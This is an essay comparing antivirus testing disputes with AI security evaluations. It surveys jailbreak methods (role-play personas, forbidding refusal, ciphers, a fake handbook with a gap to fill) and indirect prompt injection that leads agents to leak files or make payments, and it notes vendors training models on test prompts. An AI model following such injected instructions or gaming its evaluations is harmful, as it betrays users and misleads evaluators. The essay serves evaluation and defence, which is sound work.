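# What antivirus testing disputes teach about standardizing AI security evaluations

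## How antivirus products and AI systems are tested for security

Antivirus software looks for malicious programs (malware) on a computer and blocks or removes them. The companies that make it (vendors) have had their products publicly tested since at least the early 1990s. Magazines ran many of the early tests, and specialist laboratories such as AV-TEST and MRG Effitas now publish results throughout the year. Vendors and testers have long disagreed about which malware to use, how to set up the products and how to score them. In 2008 they founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to write common guidance.

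Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now undergo similar tests. The attacks in these tests are mostly text. A user may word a request to get help that the developer meant the model to withhold, or an outsider may hide instructions in a document that the model will read.

### How an antivirus product works

Most antivirus products check a file in several ways. The simplest is to compare it with known malware. The product computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and looks it up in a list of hashes from known malware, or it searches the file for code that a family of malware shares. Changing one byte of a file changes its hash, so the file no longer matches the list. The search for shared code is harder to evade, but it requires that someone has already analyzed a member of the family.

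Antivirus products therefore also watch what a program does once it runs. A program that starts encrypting every document on a disk behaves like ransomware, whatever its file looks like. Many products also perform a cloud lookup, which sends the file or its fingerprint to the vendor's servers, where the information is newer than on the user's computer.

Because the layers back each other up, testing only one or two of them cannot give an accurate picture of the whole. Harley (2017) makes this argument in *The (testing) world turned upside down* and concedes that testers often test only part of a product because testing all of it is expensive. Harley was a researcher with the antivirus company ESET, but the paper criticizes vendors' own tests as sharply as it does bad independent ones.

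### How an antivirus test runs

A tester collects malicious files, called samples, and checks that each one is malware. The tester then exposes every product to the same samples on identically prepared machines and records which ones it recognizes or stops. A product's detection rate is the share of samples it catches, so a product that stops 980 samples out of 1,000 has a rate of 98 percent. The big independent laboratories mostly gather their own samples, and vendors can examine them and dispute individual results only after the test.

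Testers run harmless files as well as malware and count how many harmless files a product flags as malicious. These false positives matter because a product that flagged every file would detect 100 percent of malware but be useless. Reviewers have not always given them much weight. Harley cites a 1993 magazine article about a product that a reviewer rated the best on the market even though false alarms had made it unusable.

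The choice of samples depends on the purpose of the test. A certification test checks whether a product reaches a fixed minimum, while a comparative test is meant to show which products do better than others. Samples that every vendor has already seen, such as those behind the WildList, a shared list of viruses found attacking real users, can work well enough for certification, because a product that misses well-known malware has something wrong with it. The same samples are nearly useless for ranking, because most products will catch almost all of them. Some laboratories both award certificates and publish figures that readers can compare.

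### Who runs the tests and who pays

Harley divides tests into internal, commissioned and independent ones. In internal testing, a vendor compares its own product with those of its competitors. This is normal and useful engineering, but a vendor that publishes the results has an interest in picking the flattering ones. In commissioned testing, a vendor pays an outside laboratory. The results look more trustworthy, and may be, but the vendor can often influence the method and decide which results to release. In independent testing, the testing organization does not design its test to suit any one vendor.

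A tester can be independent in this sense and still take money from the vendors whose products it tests. Vendors often pay to take part even in tests they dislike. Harley describes one tester who charged vendors to see the full report, to have errors corrected and to obtain the samples their products had supposedly missed. The tester also required them to sign an agreement that barred almost all public criticism of the test. The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev objected that the users of a test should pay for it, not the companies being tested. Harley agrees in principle but doubts this would work. Some large companies might buy reports, but the general public pays only indirectly, through magazines and consumer organizations.

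### Attacks on AI models

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a user tries to get around the restrictions on a model's output. Common methods include asking the model to play a character without scruples, forbidding it to refuse, and writing the request in a code or a rare language that the model understands but that its safety training hardly covered. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which the attacker shows the model an invented technical handbook with a gap in a late chapter and asks it to fill in the missing text, which is the harmful content the attacker wants.

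In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. Writers often shorten the indirect form to "prompt injection", but usage is not settled. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, while NIST lists it as one kind of direct attack.

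Injection works because a language model receives the designer's rules, the user's question and outside data, such as the text of a web page, as one sequence of words. Nothing reliably marks the outside data as material to read rather than instructions to follow. Injection is more dangerous when the model is part of an agent, a system that uses a model's output to take actions such as sending email, running programs or changing files, and then feeds the results back to the model. A planted instruction can then cause the agent to make a payment or leak a file.

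Vendors train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add guardrails, which are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Like antivirus scanners, guardrails can produce false positives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that widening the "safety margin" of its filters catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. It set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

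### How an AI security test runs

The basic measure in AI security tests is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their harmful goal. A lower rate is better for the vendor, whereas in antivirus tests a higher detection rate is better.

Goel and colleagues built their test for MLCommons, a nonprofit that publishes AI benchmarks and has members from academia and industry. They begin with 1,200 prompts that invite a hazardous answer, in twelve categories such as violent crime and privacy. They send each prompt unaltered to the model being tested, and a second AI model labels each answer as acceptable or not. They then disguise the same prompts with a set of known jailbreak techniques, send them again, and have the second model label the new answers. The main result is the difference between the two rounds: across 39 text models, the share of acceptable answers fell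 from about 80 percent to about 60 percent.

This is a static test: it uses a fixed list of attacks, the same for every model. In an adaptive test the attacker studies each response and changes the next attempt accordingly. Timm and colleagues draw the line at that feedback. A scripted follow-up question still counts as static if the tester sends the same words whatever the model answered. They left adaptive attacks out of their first edition because searching for a weakness in each model separately costs far more, though they note that such attacks do better against the strongest defenses. NIST gives a related warning, that evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could achieve. (Antivirus testers use "static" in another sense, for scanning a file without running it.)

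The types of antivirus testing have counterparts in AI security. Vendors publish internal results in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. One of Anthropic's cards from June 2026 also covers attacks by outside specialists and a live bug bounty, in which a company pays people who find weaknesses. In an independent comparative test in July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques on the leading models of four companies. They called a combination "universal" if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They also set out a minimum standard, which brings their work close to certification. A model that fails the standard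 lacks defenses that other vendors already use, though one that meets it may still be insecure.

Harmless test cases are less established in AI security testing than in antivirus testing. All 360 requests in the FAR.AI test are harmful, so a model that refused everything would have earned a perfect score. This matters because one of the two models without a universal jailbreak is Claude Fable 5, whose vendor had knowingly accepted more false positives.

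### What exactly is under test

An AI security test can examine a bare model, a model with its guardrails, or a whole agent, and the results are not interchangeable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released under two names with different levels of safeguards, so a buyer can learn little about one from a jailbreak score for the other. The system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, can also change the results. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the bare programming interface (API) that developers use.

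For agents, the success rate of attacks also depends on the environment. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical computer interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Quoting any one of these numbers as the model's attack success rate would be misleading.

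Testers can also evaluate a separate security product that guards somebody else's agent, and antivirus laboratories have already started doing so. SecureIQLab tested AI security products under AMTSO's rules, according to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). NSS Labs has announced its own test method. AMTSO circulated a draft of its guidance for such tests in June 2026 and adopted the guidance in September, according to its *Documents* page.

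The June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) evaluates a security product separately from the model it protects. If the model refuses a malicious instruction, the tester should report the refusal but give the product no credit for it. If the product raises an alert but the agent still sends the stolen data, that counts as detection without prevention. Testers should also run legitimate tasks that look risky, such as an authorized bulk export of records to an approved destination, and report false positives separately. This new guidance from the antivirus industry does not cover tests of a model's own jailbreak resistance, such as those FAR.AI and MLCommons run.

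| | Antivirus test | AI security test |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A whole product, or some of its layers | A bare model, a model with guardrails, an agent, or a product that guards an agent |
| Attack | A malicious file (sample) | A jailbreak or a planted instruction (test case) |
| Harmless control | Clean files and programs | Ordinary requests; authorized tasks that look risky |
| Failure | Missed malware, or a blocked harmless file | A harmful answer or action, or a blocked harmless request |
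| Who supplies attacks | Testers' own collections, shared collections, sometimes vendors | Published research, online forums, testers, sometimes vendors |
| Who pays | Often the vendors; readers indirectly | Vendors for their own tests; nonprofits and industry associations for some public ones |

### Where the comparison breaks down

Four differences between the fields limit what one can borrow from the other.

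A language model can answer the same input differently on different runs, because it normally chooses each word partly at random. An antivirus scanner with a fixed version and a fixed list of known malware gives the same verdict on the same file every time, although cloud lookups have made verdicts less consistent. One run per test case is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a scanner. AMTSO's draft advises testers to repeat runs where the variation affects the result, and to report the spread of outcomes instead of a single pass or fail.

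Attacks on models are also written in ordinary language, which anyone can rewrite with almost no effort. Timm and colleagues started from 67 techniques. Twenty-one are optional additions, which alone allow about two million combinations, and with the rest the number of usable variants passes 100 million. Malware authors have had kits for producing variants for decades, so the difference is one of degree, but altering a program without breaking it takes some care, while a new jailbreak needs only new wording. Vendors also patch exact prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote published jailbreaks instead of copying them.

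A vendor can train a model on the prompts used to test it. Antivirus vendors have done something similar; Harley recalls companies that made their products detect files they knew to be harmless, because popular test collections contained them. Each such entry affects only one file, whereas training on test prompts changes the model more diffusely. It may improve the answers to similar requests or only to those on the list, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone. Developers can also train on test prompts by accident, because they gather much of their training text from the web, where public test prompts appear. The MLCommons safety benchmark keeps an official set of prompts hidden for this reason, but the jailbreak test of 2025 drew its prompts from the public practice set.

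Finally, whether an AI system's output is harmful is often a matter of judgment. Antivirus testers also face gray areas, chiefly "possibly unwanted" programs that some users install on purpose, but they can run most samples and see what they do. An answer about chemistry may help either a student or someone planning a poisoning. The outside experts who reviewed FAR.AI's requests agreed less on chemistry and explosives than on other subjects, because procedures in those fields also have legitimate uses.

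Since people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, testers use another AI model for most of the judging, which introduces errors. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, it had missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failed ones as successes. The MLCommons judge passed 17.1 percent of harmful answers as acceptable and flagged 29.7 percent of acceptable ones as harmful. Those errors are large compared with the 20-point drop the judge was meant to measure, and MLCommons advises against relying on it for high-stakes decisions.

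## Choosing attacks and keeping the list current

No tester can run every known attack, so a test's result depends first on who picks the attacks and how often they update the selection. From the mid-1990s, many antivirus testers relied on one shared list of viruses, the WildList. Its critics identified most of the flaws such a list can have, and several of those flaws apply to public suites of jailbreaks and prompt injections.

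### How the WildList began

Joe Wells, who started the list, had encountered this problem as a product reviewer for a business magazine. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Palfrey, 1994) reports that two vendors sent him their latest viruses along with their latest scanners. A review based on those viruses would have favored the two vendors, so Wells sent copies to two competitors to let them update their products. The competitors accepted the files but refused on ethical grounds to release their own collections, even if that meant lower review scores.

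Wells soon joined the antivirus industry. Kaspersky dates the first WildList to July 1993. Researchers already knew of thousands of viruses, but few ever infected anyone, and Wells wanted to find out which ones did. In early 1994 he put the number in the wild at just over 100.

Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (1995) preserves the list's February 1, 1995 issue. Sixteen participants, twelve of them linked to an antivirus product, reported viruses from real incidents. A report counted only if the participant had received a sample and identified it. A virus entered the main part of the list if at least two participants had reported it, and 106 qualified. Another 91, each reported by only one participant but from more than one site, went into a supplementary part. Wells removed any virus that nobody had reported for over a year.

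Requiring reports from at least two participants filtered out flukes and made it harder for a vendor to slip in a rare virus that only its own product could detect. But the rule did not measure how common a virus was. Michelangelo, which all 16 participants had reported, had the same standing as a virus reported by only two.

Within a few years, certifiers depended on the list. By 1999 a WildList Organization with five directors ran it, and ICSA, Secure Computing and the trade magazine Virus Bulletin all gave awards to products that detected every virus in the main part of the list. Virus Bulletin's award, the VB100, also required a product to raise no false alarms. Mikko Hyppönen of the vendor F-Secure, a participant in the WildList, told The Register that a virus missing from the list was not a real-world threat.

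### Who reports an attack, and why

Another participant, Bontchev, disagreed. His 1999 paper *The WildList* traced many of the list's errors to the way reports reached it. His first example was his own company, FRISK Software, which made F-PROT. FRISK's partner Data Fellows sold F-SECURE, and both companies had distributors around the world. When a customer of any of them found a new virus, the sample usually went up the chain to FRISK, and several people along the way might report it. Readers of the list would then see two companies and two products behind what was really one incident, which was enough to satisfy the rule of two reporters.

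Linked reporters inflated the list, but Bontchev thought underreporting was a far worse problem. Users rarely contact a vendor about a virus that their product removes without trouble. Alan Solomon, another antivirus maker, had shown this with a virus called Cascade. Hardly anyone was reporting Cascade any more, and some researchers thought it was extinct. Solomon released a version of his product with the Cascade removal routine switched off, and many reports came in. The virus had been circulating all along, but the popular products had removed it so well that few users called technical support.

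Bontchev could also estimate how far reports fell short of infections for one virus. W97M/Groov.A uploaded a small file to FRISK's server whenever it spread from a Windows 98 machine. FRISK received several hundred thousand of these files. At five to seven files per machine, that meant tens of thousands of infected computers. In the same period, FRISK received two reports with a sample, the only kind the WildList accepted.

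Vendors may have held back reports too. A virus called ColdApe sent emails to the editor of Virus Bulletin, who therefore knew of hundreds of infected sites. Many victims were customers of Network Associates or Symantec, yet no participant from either company had reported the virus. Bontchev suspected that some vendors avoided reporting viruses their current products missed. He had no direct proof, and eight years later other critics of the list still called the same suspicion speculation.

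All this made Hyppönen's inference unreliable. Someone had almost certainly found a listed virus in the wild, but a virus might be missing because it was rare, because it was so easy to remove that nobody complained, or because the people who knew about it had reasons to keep quiet.

Old viruses were also hard to remove from the list. The organization asked its reporters to name the viruses they had *not* seen in the past eight months. People who handled thousands of viruses a month could not answer that, so they left the question blank and entries stayed on the list almost indefinitely. Bontchev proposed that reporters send dated reports of what they did see and that the organization work out from these which viruses had gone unseen. He also wanted antivirus products to report infections automatically, with the user's consent and with confidential text stripped from the samples. He foresaw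 that automatic reporting would be abused, because some virus writers already regarded a place on the list as an honor and could generate false reports by scanning their own collections.

### What a pass proves

In 1999, the main list held two or three hundred of the more than 43,000 known viruses. Bontchev concluded that the certifiers were misinterpreting their results. He thought a product that missed viruses on the list was too bad to consider, but one that caught them all still needed further tests to establish whether it was any good. One major vendor had already announced that it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary.

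Unlisted viruses could also do harm, since anyone could download them from virus exchange sites. One of FRISK's American customers had 3,500 workstations infected with W97M/Ded.A, a Russian virus that had not been widespread anywhere, because somebody downloaded it from such a site to test antivirus products and let it escape. An attack can therefore go from a collection into the wild in a day, before a list built from past incidents includes it.

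### How far the list fell behind

By 2007 criminals had largely replaced hobbyists as malware writers, and they preferred Trojan horses, which pose as useful programs and do not copy themselves. The WildList accepted only self-replicating malware, and Marx and Dessmann (2007) described how the shift affected it in *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* They worked at AV-TEST, which ran competing tests with much larger collections, but most of their evidence came from the published lists and vendors' statistics. The vendor Panda classified 83 percent of new malware in the first half of 2007 as Trojans and 8 percent as worms. Of the ten threats that Microsoft's desktop products blocked most often, only one could have qualified for the WildList. The list still suited email, where eight of Microsoft's top ten qualified, though most of those were old worms that any product would stop.

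The reporting network had also declined. The May 2007 list named 84 reporters, but only 11 had reported anything. In May 2000, 21 reporters had sent in the LoveLetter worm, while no new entry in the May 2007 list came from more than three. Reporters had to be named individuals and had to fill in a form soon after it arrived, and no colleague could do it for them when they were ill or on holiday. Only 10 to 15 percent of the named reporters seemed to be independent of the vendors.

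The list gained about 20 entries a month in early 2007, while AV-TEST was collecting about 225,000 new malicious files a month. The ratio of more than 11,000 to one exaggerates the gap because the units differ. Each list entry names a variant, such as Netsky.P, but a malware author can repack one variant into thousands of files with new hashes, each of which counts as a new file. Marx and Dessmann acknowledged that file counts are a poor guide to the number of malware families. They estimated that a healthy list would gain between 100 and 1,000 entries a month, which is 5 to 50 times what this one gained. AV-TEST's monthly intake had also grown more than twentyfold since the end of 2004, while additions to the list had fallen from an average of 36 a month in 2005.

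Delays in publishing the list made matters worse. In early 2003 the organization published each list within about a week of the month's end, but by 2007 it took about 40 days. The May 2007 list came out around July 10, when that month's reports were 40 to 70 days old. Many testers used a list that had been out for about three months, to give vendors time to add detection for all the samples, so the reports were 130 to 160 days old by the time of the test. The viruses themselves could be older, since they had been spreading before anyone reported them.

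Marx and Dessmann suggested a different use for the list. A tester could run an archived copy of the product version that users had at the end of May against the viruses on the May list. The result would show whether the product had protected users while those viruses were spreading, and vendors could not improve their results afterward by studying the list.

### The dispute of 2008

Much of the industry accepted the criticism in private. *AV industry comments on anti-malware testing* (Abrams, 2007) reported that researchers and testers at a May 2007 workshop in Reykjavik agreed almost unanimously that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protects users. According to AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList*, most of the vendors' technical staff at the workshop admitted that they liked WildList-based tests because the tests were easy to pass and good for marketing. AV-Comparatives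 is a testing laboratory and had its own larger tests to promote. Marx and Dessmann noted an incentive on the other side, because the list's owner sold certifications and could sell more of them if the list was easy.

Landesman (2007), in *The wild WildList*, conceded nearly all the list's faults but defended it anyway. Fake antivirus products that reported nonexistent infections and charged users to remove them were spreading at the time. Users could not judge such a product themselves, but they could check whether it had passed a recognized test with a clear minimum standard. Landesman also credited the list with raising detection across the industry, because vendors had to cooperate and share samples to do well.

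The dispute became public in June 2008, when Trend Micro announced that it would withdraw from the VB100. Its technology chief, Raimund Genes, complained in The Register's *Trend withdraws from 'irrelevant' VB100 anti-virus test* (2008) that the test ran without an internet connection and measured only how well products matched known patterns, while newer products also watched how programs behaved. Trend Micro had failed recent rounds, but Genes denied that this was the reason. In the same article, Andreas Marx pointed out that the April list had 678 entries and that his laboratory received as many new samples in under an hour. Seltzer (2008), in *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, found two Windows 95 viruses on that list and no variant of Storm, the best-known malware outbreak of the period. Vendors had to keep detecting the Windows 95 viruses to stay certified for Windows XP and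 Vista, even though the viruses almost certainly could not run on those systems.

Panda Security had already stopped taking part in the VB100, but it denied boycotting the list and published figures to support its denial. From January to May 2008, 19 reporters made about 14,600 submissions that reached the main or supplementary list. Panda and Microsoft together made 41 percent of these, and the two independent reporters made about 5 percent. McAfee, one of the largest vendors, made two submissions. The figures count a virus again each month that someone reports it, so they measure effort rather than new discoveries, but they show how few companies determined the list's contents.

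Most vendors stayed, and SC Magazine's *Trend Micro to boycott security tests* counted 37 that still took part, including Symantec. A Symantec spokesman argued in iTnews' *Symantec pledges support to VB100 tests* that no set of samples is perfect and a tester has to pick some point in time. Hawes (2008) replied for Virus Bulletin in *A commitment to quality and reliability* that the VB100 checked basic competence with a small set of undisputed samples, all of which vendors should already have had. Virus Bulletin had never claimed that the test covered all malware or ranked products. Hawes added that a single pass or failure meant little and that readers should look for a steady record over several years.

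Hawes's account of the test is consistent with Bontchev's view that only a failure is very informative. The weakness was how vendors advertised the award. A buyer who saw "VB100" on a box had no reason to think it meant only basic competence. Genes complained that vendors valued the label so much that they kept old signatures in their products just to earn it.

### The Real Time Threat List

The list's managers tried to repair it. ICSA Labs, which had taken over the WildList and later became part of Verizon, planned a version that reporters would update continuously (Hughes, *Real-time WildList*). According to Verizon's *ICSA Labs Enhances Anti-Virus Testing Program to Include ‘Extended WildList’*, ICSA Labs later added an "Extended WildList" with Trojans and keyloggers. Meanwhile, most mainstream testers supplemented or replaced the list with tests that run the malware and let the whole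 product respond, as Harley and Lee observed in *Call of the WildList*.

*The Real Time Threat List* (Wegele, Zwienenberg and Ford, 2013) introduced a database that AMTSO built. Vendors submit files and web addresses to it, and testers can download them immediately. An entry can include the dates when the submitter first and last saw the threat, its country and an estimate of how common it is. Testers can therefore choose only common threats from the past week, for example, which they could never do with the WildList.

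AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025) reports about 75,000 submissions a month. Members must upload at least 200 samples a day to get full access, which addresses the problem of the 73 silent reporters in May 2007 but also rewards volume. AMTSO considers 90 percent of the samples malicious, so about 7,500 a month are not, and testers must check the feed before using it. Nearly 30 percent of new samples appear on the RTTL before anywhere else. Faster reporting has not made the supply much more independent of the vendors, however. National and sectoral computer emergency teams, which do not sell antivirus products, contribute between 225 and 800 of the roughly 18,500 samples submitted each week, or at most about 4 percent.

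Verizon eventually closed the WildList. AMTSO then launched a successor, the ThreatList, asking reporters for only their most common samples and new attacks seen in the wild, and giving an elected board control over admission. These rules might have corrected the RTTL's bias toward quantity, but after trials in 2024 and 2025, AMTSO halted the project and planned to move its main features into the RTTL.

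Certifiers now get their samples from different sources. AV-Comparatives' *Certification Tests* names the RTTL as its source. Virus Bulletin's VB100, the test that did most to make the WildList important, used the entire list under version 1.2 of its *VB100 Methodology*, with the RTTL as a fallback. By version 1.4, Virus Bulletin was frequently compiling a new set of 1,000 to 2,000 recent samples. These come mainly from threats that it has itself met in the wild, according to its *VB100 FAQs*.

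### Where AI test suites get their attacks

Public AI security suites draw largely on published research and online forums. Wells listed a virus because it had infected somebody's computer, whereas a jailbreak usually gets into a suite because somebody has described it, whether or not anyone has used it to do harm.

The attacks in such suites can be older than the WildList's samples were. By December 2026, the attacks in the 2025 MLCommons test are at least eleven months old, more than twice the typical age of a WildList sample when products were tested on it. Several generations of models have appeared in that time.

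But old jailbreaks can still work. The best evidence is FAR.AI's July 2026 results, which come from testing reworked public techniques on leading models of that summer. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so such techniques still worked well against two of the four vendors. It found none for the other two models. A count of universal jailbreaks therefore gives both the best possible score, and a buyer cannot tell which is safer. Bontchev saw the same defect in the WildList.

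The wording of a jailbreak seems to stop working much sooner than the technique behind it, because vendors patch widely circulated prompts first. In antivirus terms, the wording resembles a file's hash, and the technique resembles the code that a whole family shares. A suite that stores only exact prompts will therefore overstate how much safety has improved. Counting prompts is also misleading, for the same reason that counting Marx and Dessmann's 225,000 files was. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in an enormous number of ways, but the test doesn't cover that many kinds of attack.

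Prompt injections can also go stale because they depend on details of the agent's setup. An instruction planted in an email may work only if the agent has a certain tool or reads messages in a certain order. If the vendor renames the tool, the attack may fail even though the model is no more resistant than before.

Data on real attacks are much harder to get than published techniques. The WildList depended on victims who noticed an infection and complained, but someone who jailbreaks a model has no reason to report it, and the victim of an injection may never learn why the agent forwarded a file. Vendors can search the conversations on their own servers, but they will mostly find attacks that their filters recognize, and they have no logs for models that people run on their own computers. A list drawn from vendors' logs would probably be biased toward attacks that models already handle well,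 whereas antivirus users reported what their products handled badly. Bug bounties provide some of the missing data, but they show what paid specialists can find, which may differ from what criminals use.

Bontchev's worry about confidential documents also applies here, since an attack found in a conversation log may contain private text. A shared collection of attacks found in real use would need a way to remove that text and some protection against people who invent attacks and submit them to get them listed.

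A test suite can show that a model resists a given set of techniques, but without field data on how often attackers use each one, nobody can convert the suite's score into the risk that a user faces. The lack of such data is not a reason to leave out attacks that no one has seen in use. The Ded.A outbreak began with a download from a public site, and a published jailbreak is even easier to copy.

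### The MLCommons attack taxonomy

In February 2026 MLCommons published a classification of jailbreaks and a method for building tests from it. It covers single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message and needs no access to the model's internals. MLCommons objects that existing tests rely on informal collections of attacks. Two organizations may both report "jailbreak resistance" after testing different things, and neither can easily justify its coverage to an auditor.

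The new taxonomy sorts attacks by mechanism, meaning how they manipulate the model while it is producing an answer. Many earlier schemes sorted them by outcome. Suppose one prompt hides a request in a cipher, another asks the model to play a character without scruples, and both obtain instructions for a weapon. The outcome is the same, but a vendor would need different defenses against the two attacks. Separating them by mechanism lets a tester see which defense is missing.

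The categories form a tree. The same rules govern how each level divides into the next, and every attack belongs to exactly one of the final categories, or leaves. Two people who label the same attack should therefore reach the same answer. Each leaf must also be concrete enough for a tester to write attacks that fit it. The method calls for several variants of each attack, documented rules for selecting among them, and code that lets others regenerate the prompts. Testers run each request with and without the attack and compare the results, as in the 2025 test. They should also measure the automated judge's errors separately for each family of attacks, because a low average error rate can hide one family that the judge consistently misclassifies.

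Antivirus testers had trouble for years because they lacked an agreed way to identify an attack. Bontchev mentions one virus that eight products called by eight different names. In one Virus Bulletin review, F-PROT failed on One_Half, a listed virus that FRISK had made sure it could detect, because the magazine had used a variant that was not the one on the list. A leaf with reproducible prompts should make this kind of confusion rarer.

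An attack with several parts will be difficult to assign to one leaf. FAR.AI's strongest attacks were combinations, and a combination that puts a coded request into a role-play seems to belong on two leaves. A taxonomy can give priority to one mechanism or add leaves for common combinations, but either way the labels will omit some of what made the attack work. Sorting by mechanism also doesn't determine how many test cases each leaf should get. Equal numbers would give an obscure trick the same weight as a popular one, much as the WildList gave Michelangelo the same weight as a virus with two reporters.

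MLCommons presented the taxonomy as groundwork and released no scores with it. MLCommons still has to implement attacks for every branch. It plans to revise the taxonomy as new techniques appear and to extend the work to prompts that combine text and images.

### Choices for a suite's maintainer

AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) says test samples should ideally be fresh, diverse, common in the real world and independent of vendors, but that no single source meets all of these criteria. Samples from outside the industry are more independent but take more work to check, while commercial feeds arrive checked but may favor the companies that provide them. AMTSO advises testers who use vendor feeds to balance them before the test begins. It also warns against padding a set with near-duplicates, since larger sets are usually less well checked. An AI test suite could follow this advice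 by combining published techniques, attacks from vendors' logs and bounties, and attacks by its own testers. It could also report results for each source separately, which would make it easy to spot a vendor that does well only on the attacks it supplied.

A maintainer who knows which reporters are affiliated with each other can reasonably require two independent reports before describing an attack as "in the wild", but requiring two before including an attack at all is too slow. Bontchev wanted testers to use both parts of the WildList and publish two results. A jailbreak suite could likewise include a documented technique from a single source and list it separately from techniques that attackers are known to use.

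**Removal.** An attack may disappear from reports because attackers have dropped it or because every product now stops it. Solomon's experiment with Cascade showed how easily one can mistake a blocked attack for an abandoned one. If a maintainer deletes every jailbreak that current models resist, nobody will notice when a new vendor or a careless update makes a model vulnerable to one again. It is better to move these jailbreaks to a separate set that every model should pass, so they don't dilute the main score. Maintainers can delete an attack if no current system uses the tool or file format it targets, as with Seltzer's Windows 95 viruses.

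**Refresh interval.** Updating the list monthly was enough in the early 1990s but too slow by 2007, when vendors updated their products every few hours. The interval for an AI test suite should depend on how fast vendors patch. Vendors patch specific wordings before the underlying techniques, so a maintainer can generate new wordings for each round of tests and revise the list of techniques less often, after people have had time to examine the additions. Frequent updates also limit how much vendors can tune their products to a public list, though they don't prevent it.

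**Versions.** Updating a test suite makes old and new scores harder to compare. Virus Bulletin numbers its methodology and publishes a log of changes, so readers can see when two results come from different tests. To measure progress, a maintainer also needs to run the same model on both versions. Suppose attacks succeed 10 percent of the time against an old model on version 1 of a suite, and 25 percent of the time against its successor on version 2. The successor looks worse, but if attacks succeed 40 percent of the time against the old model on version 2, the successor is better and the new attacks are harder. Publishing results for each technique also helps, because others can then recompute scores on the test cases that both versions share. The maintainer needs to test the old model on the new version when the suite changes, because the vendor may later withdraw that model.

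## Checking that each test case is a real attack

A file labeled as malware may be a text file, a damaged program or a virus that never worked. If the tester leaves such files in the set, a more accurate product can score lower than a less accurate one, because it loses points for correctly ignoring harmless files.

Suppose a tester collects 100 files and assumes they are all malware, but 20 are harmless. Product A flags all 100. Product B flags 78 of the 80 malicious files and none of the harmless ones. If the tester counts every file as malware, A detects 100 percent and B detects 78 percent. Once the tester removes the harmless files, B's detection rate rises to 97.5 percent (78 out of 80). A still detects all the malware, but it also flagged all 20 harmless files.

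More generally, let *h* be the share of harmless files in the set, *d* the share of real malware that a product detects, and *f* the share of harmless files that it flags. The uncorrected score is (1 − *h*)*d* + *hf*. False positives raise this score, and product B could not have scored above 80 percent, however good it was.

### Simulated viruses and the EICAR file

Some reviewers tested products on simulated viruses and assumed that every product should detect them. Harley quotes a 1993 magazine article that lists this as a way to make a good product look bad. The technology site CNET did it in 2000, using the Rosenthal Utilities, a program that generates imitation viruses. According to Virus Bulletin (2000), CNET's reviewers also modified copies of the LoveLetter worm, which in effect created two new variants.

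Joe Wells, who had started the WildList, wrote CNET an open letter in protest. Sunbelt Software's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing* reprints much of it. Wells explained that products recognize a virus by different parts of its code and data, and that a tester cannot know which parts a given product checks. To be sure of including the parts every product checks, a simulator would have to reproduce the whole virus in the right order, which would create a real virus. Wells concluded that such a test "inverts the test results", because a product is right to ignore a simulated virus and wrong to report an infection.

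Nineteen prominent antivirus figures co-signed the letter, according to Help Net Security's *We Will Find the Way …*, but it had little effect. Nearly two years later, CNET published a scathing review of ESET's NOD32, which had a solid record of detecting every WildList virus in Virus Bulletin's tests. Virus Bulletin's *Outraged of Slovakia* (2002) found that the reviewer had again used the Rosenthal Utilities and no viruses.

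Wells's argument is strongest for products that identify particular viruses by their code. It is weaker for products that watch behavior, which might reasonably flag a harmless program that performs the same steps as an attack. Harley rejects simulation for these products too. He argues that a simulator reflects one person's idea of an attack while products rely on very different clues, so detecting a simulator shows only that a product detects that simulator.

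The EICAR test file is a short, harmless program that most antivirus products flag by agreement, so that users can check that the product is installed and switched on. AMTSO's *Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2012) notes that products are not required to detect it and that not all do. A product may also respond to it differently than to real malware. Even so, malware statistics have included the file. In 2000 a researcher told Virus Bulletin that Trend Micro was listing it as a virus in the wild.

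The best-known misuse came in August 2007, when Untangle, a maker of network security software, staged an "AV Fight Club" at the LinuxWorld show in San Francisco. One contestant was ClamAV, a free open-source scanner that Untangle used in its own product. eWeek's *Untangle Weaves Controversial Web With AV Test* describes three sets of files: one from EICAR's website, one from the mailbox of Untangle employee Dirk Morris, and one from users. Only ClamAV, Norton and Kaspersky caught everything in the first two sets.

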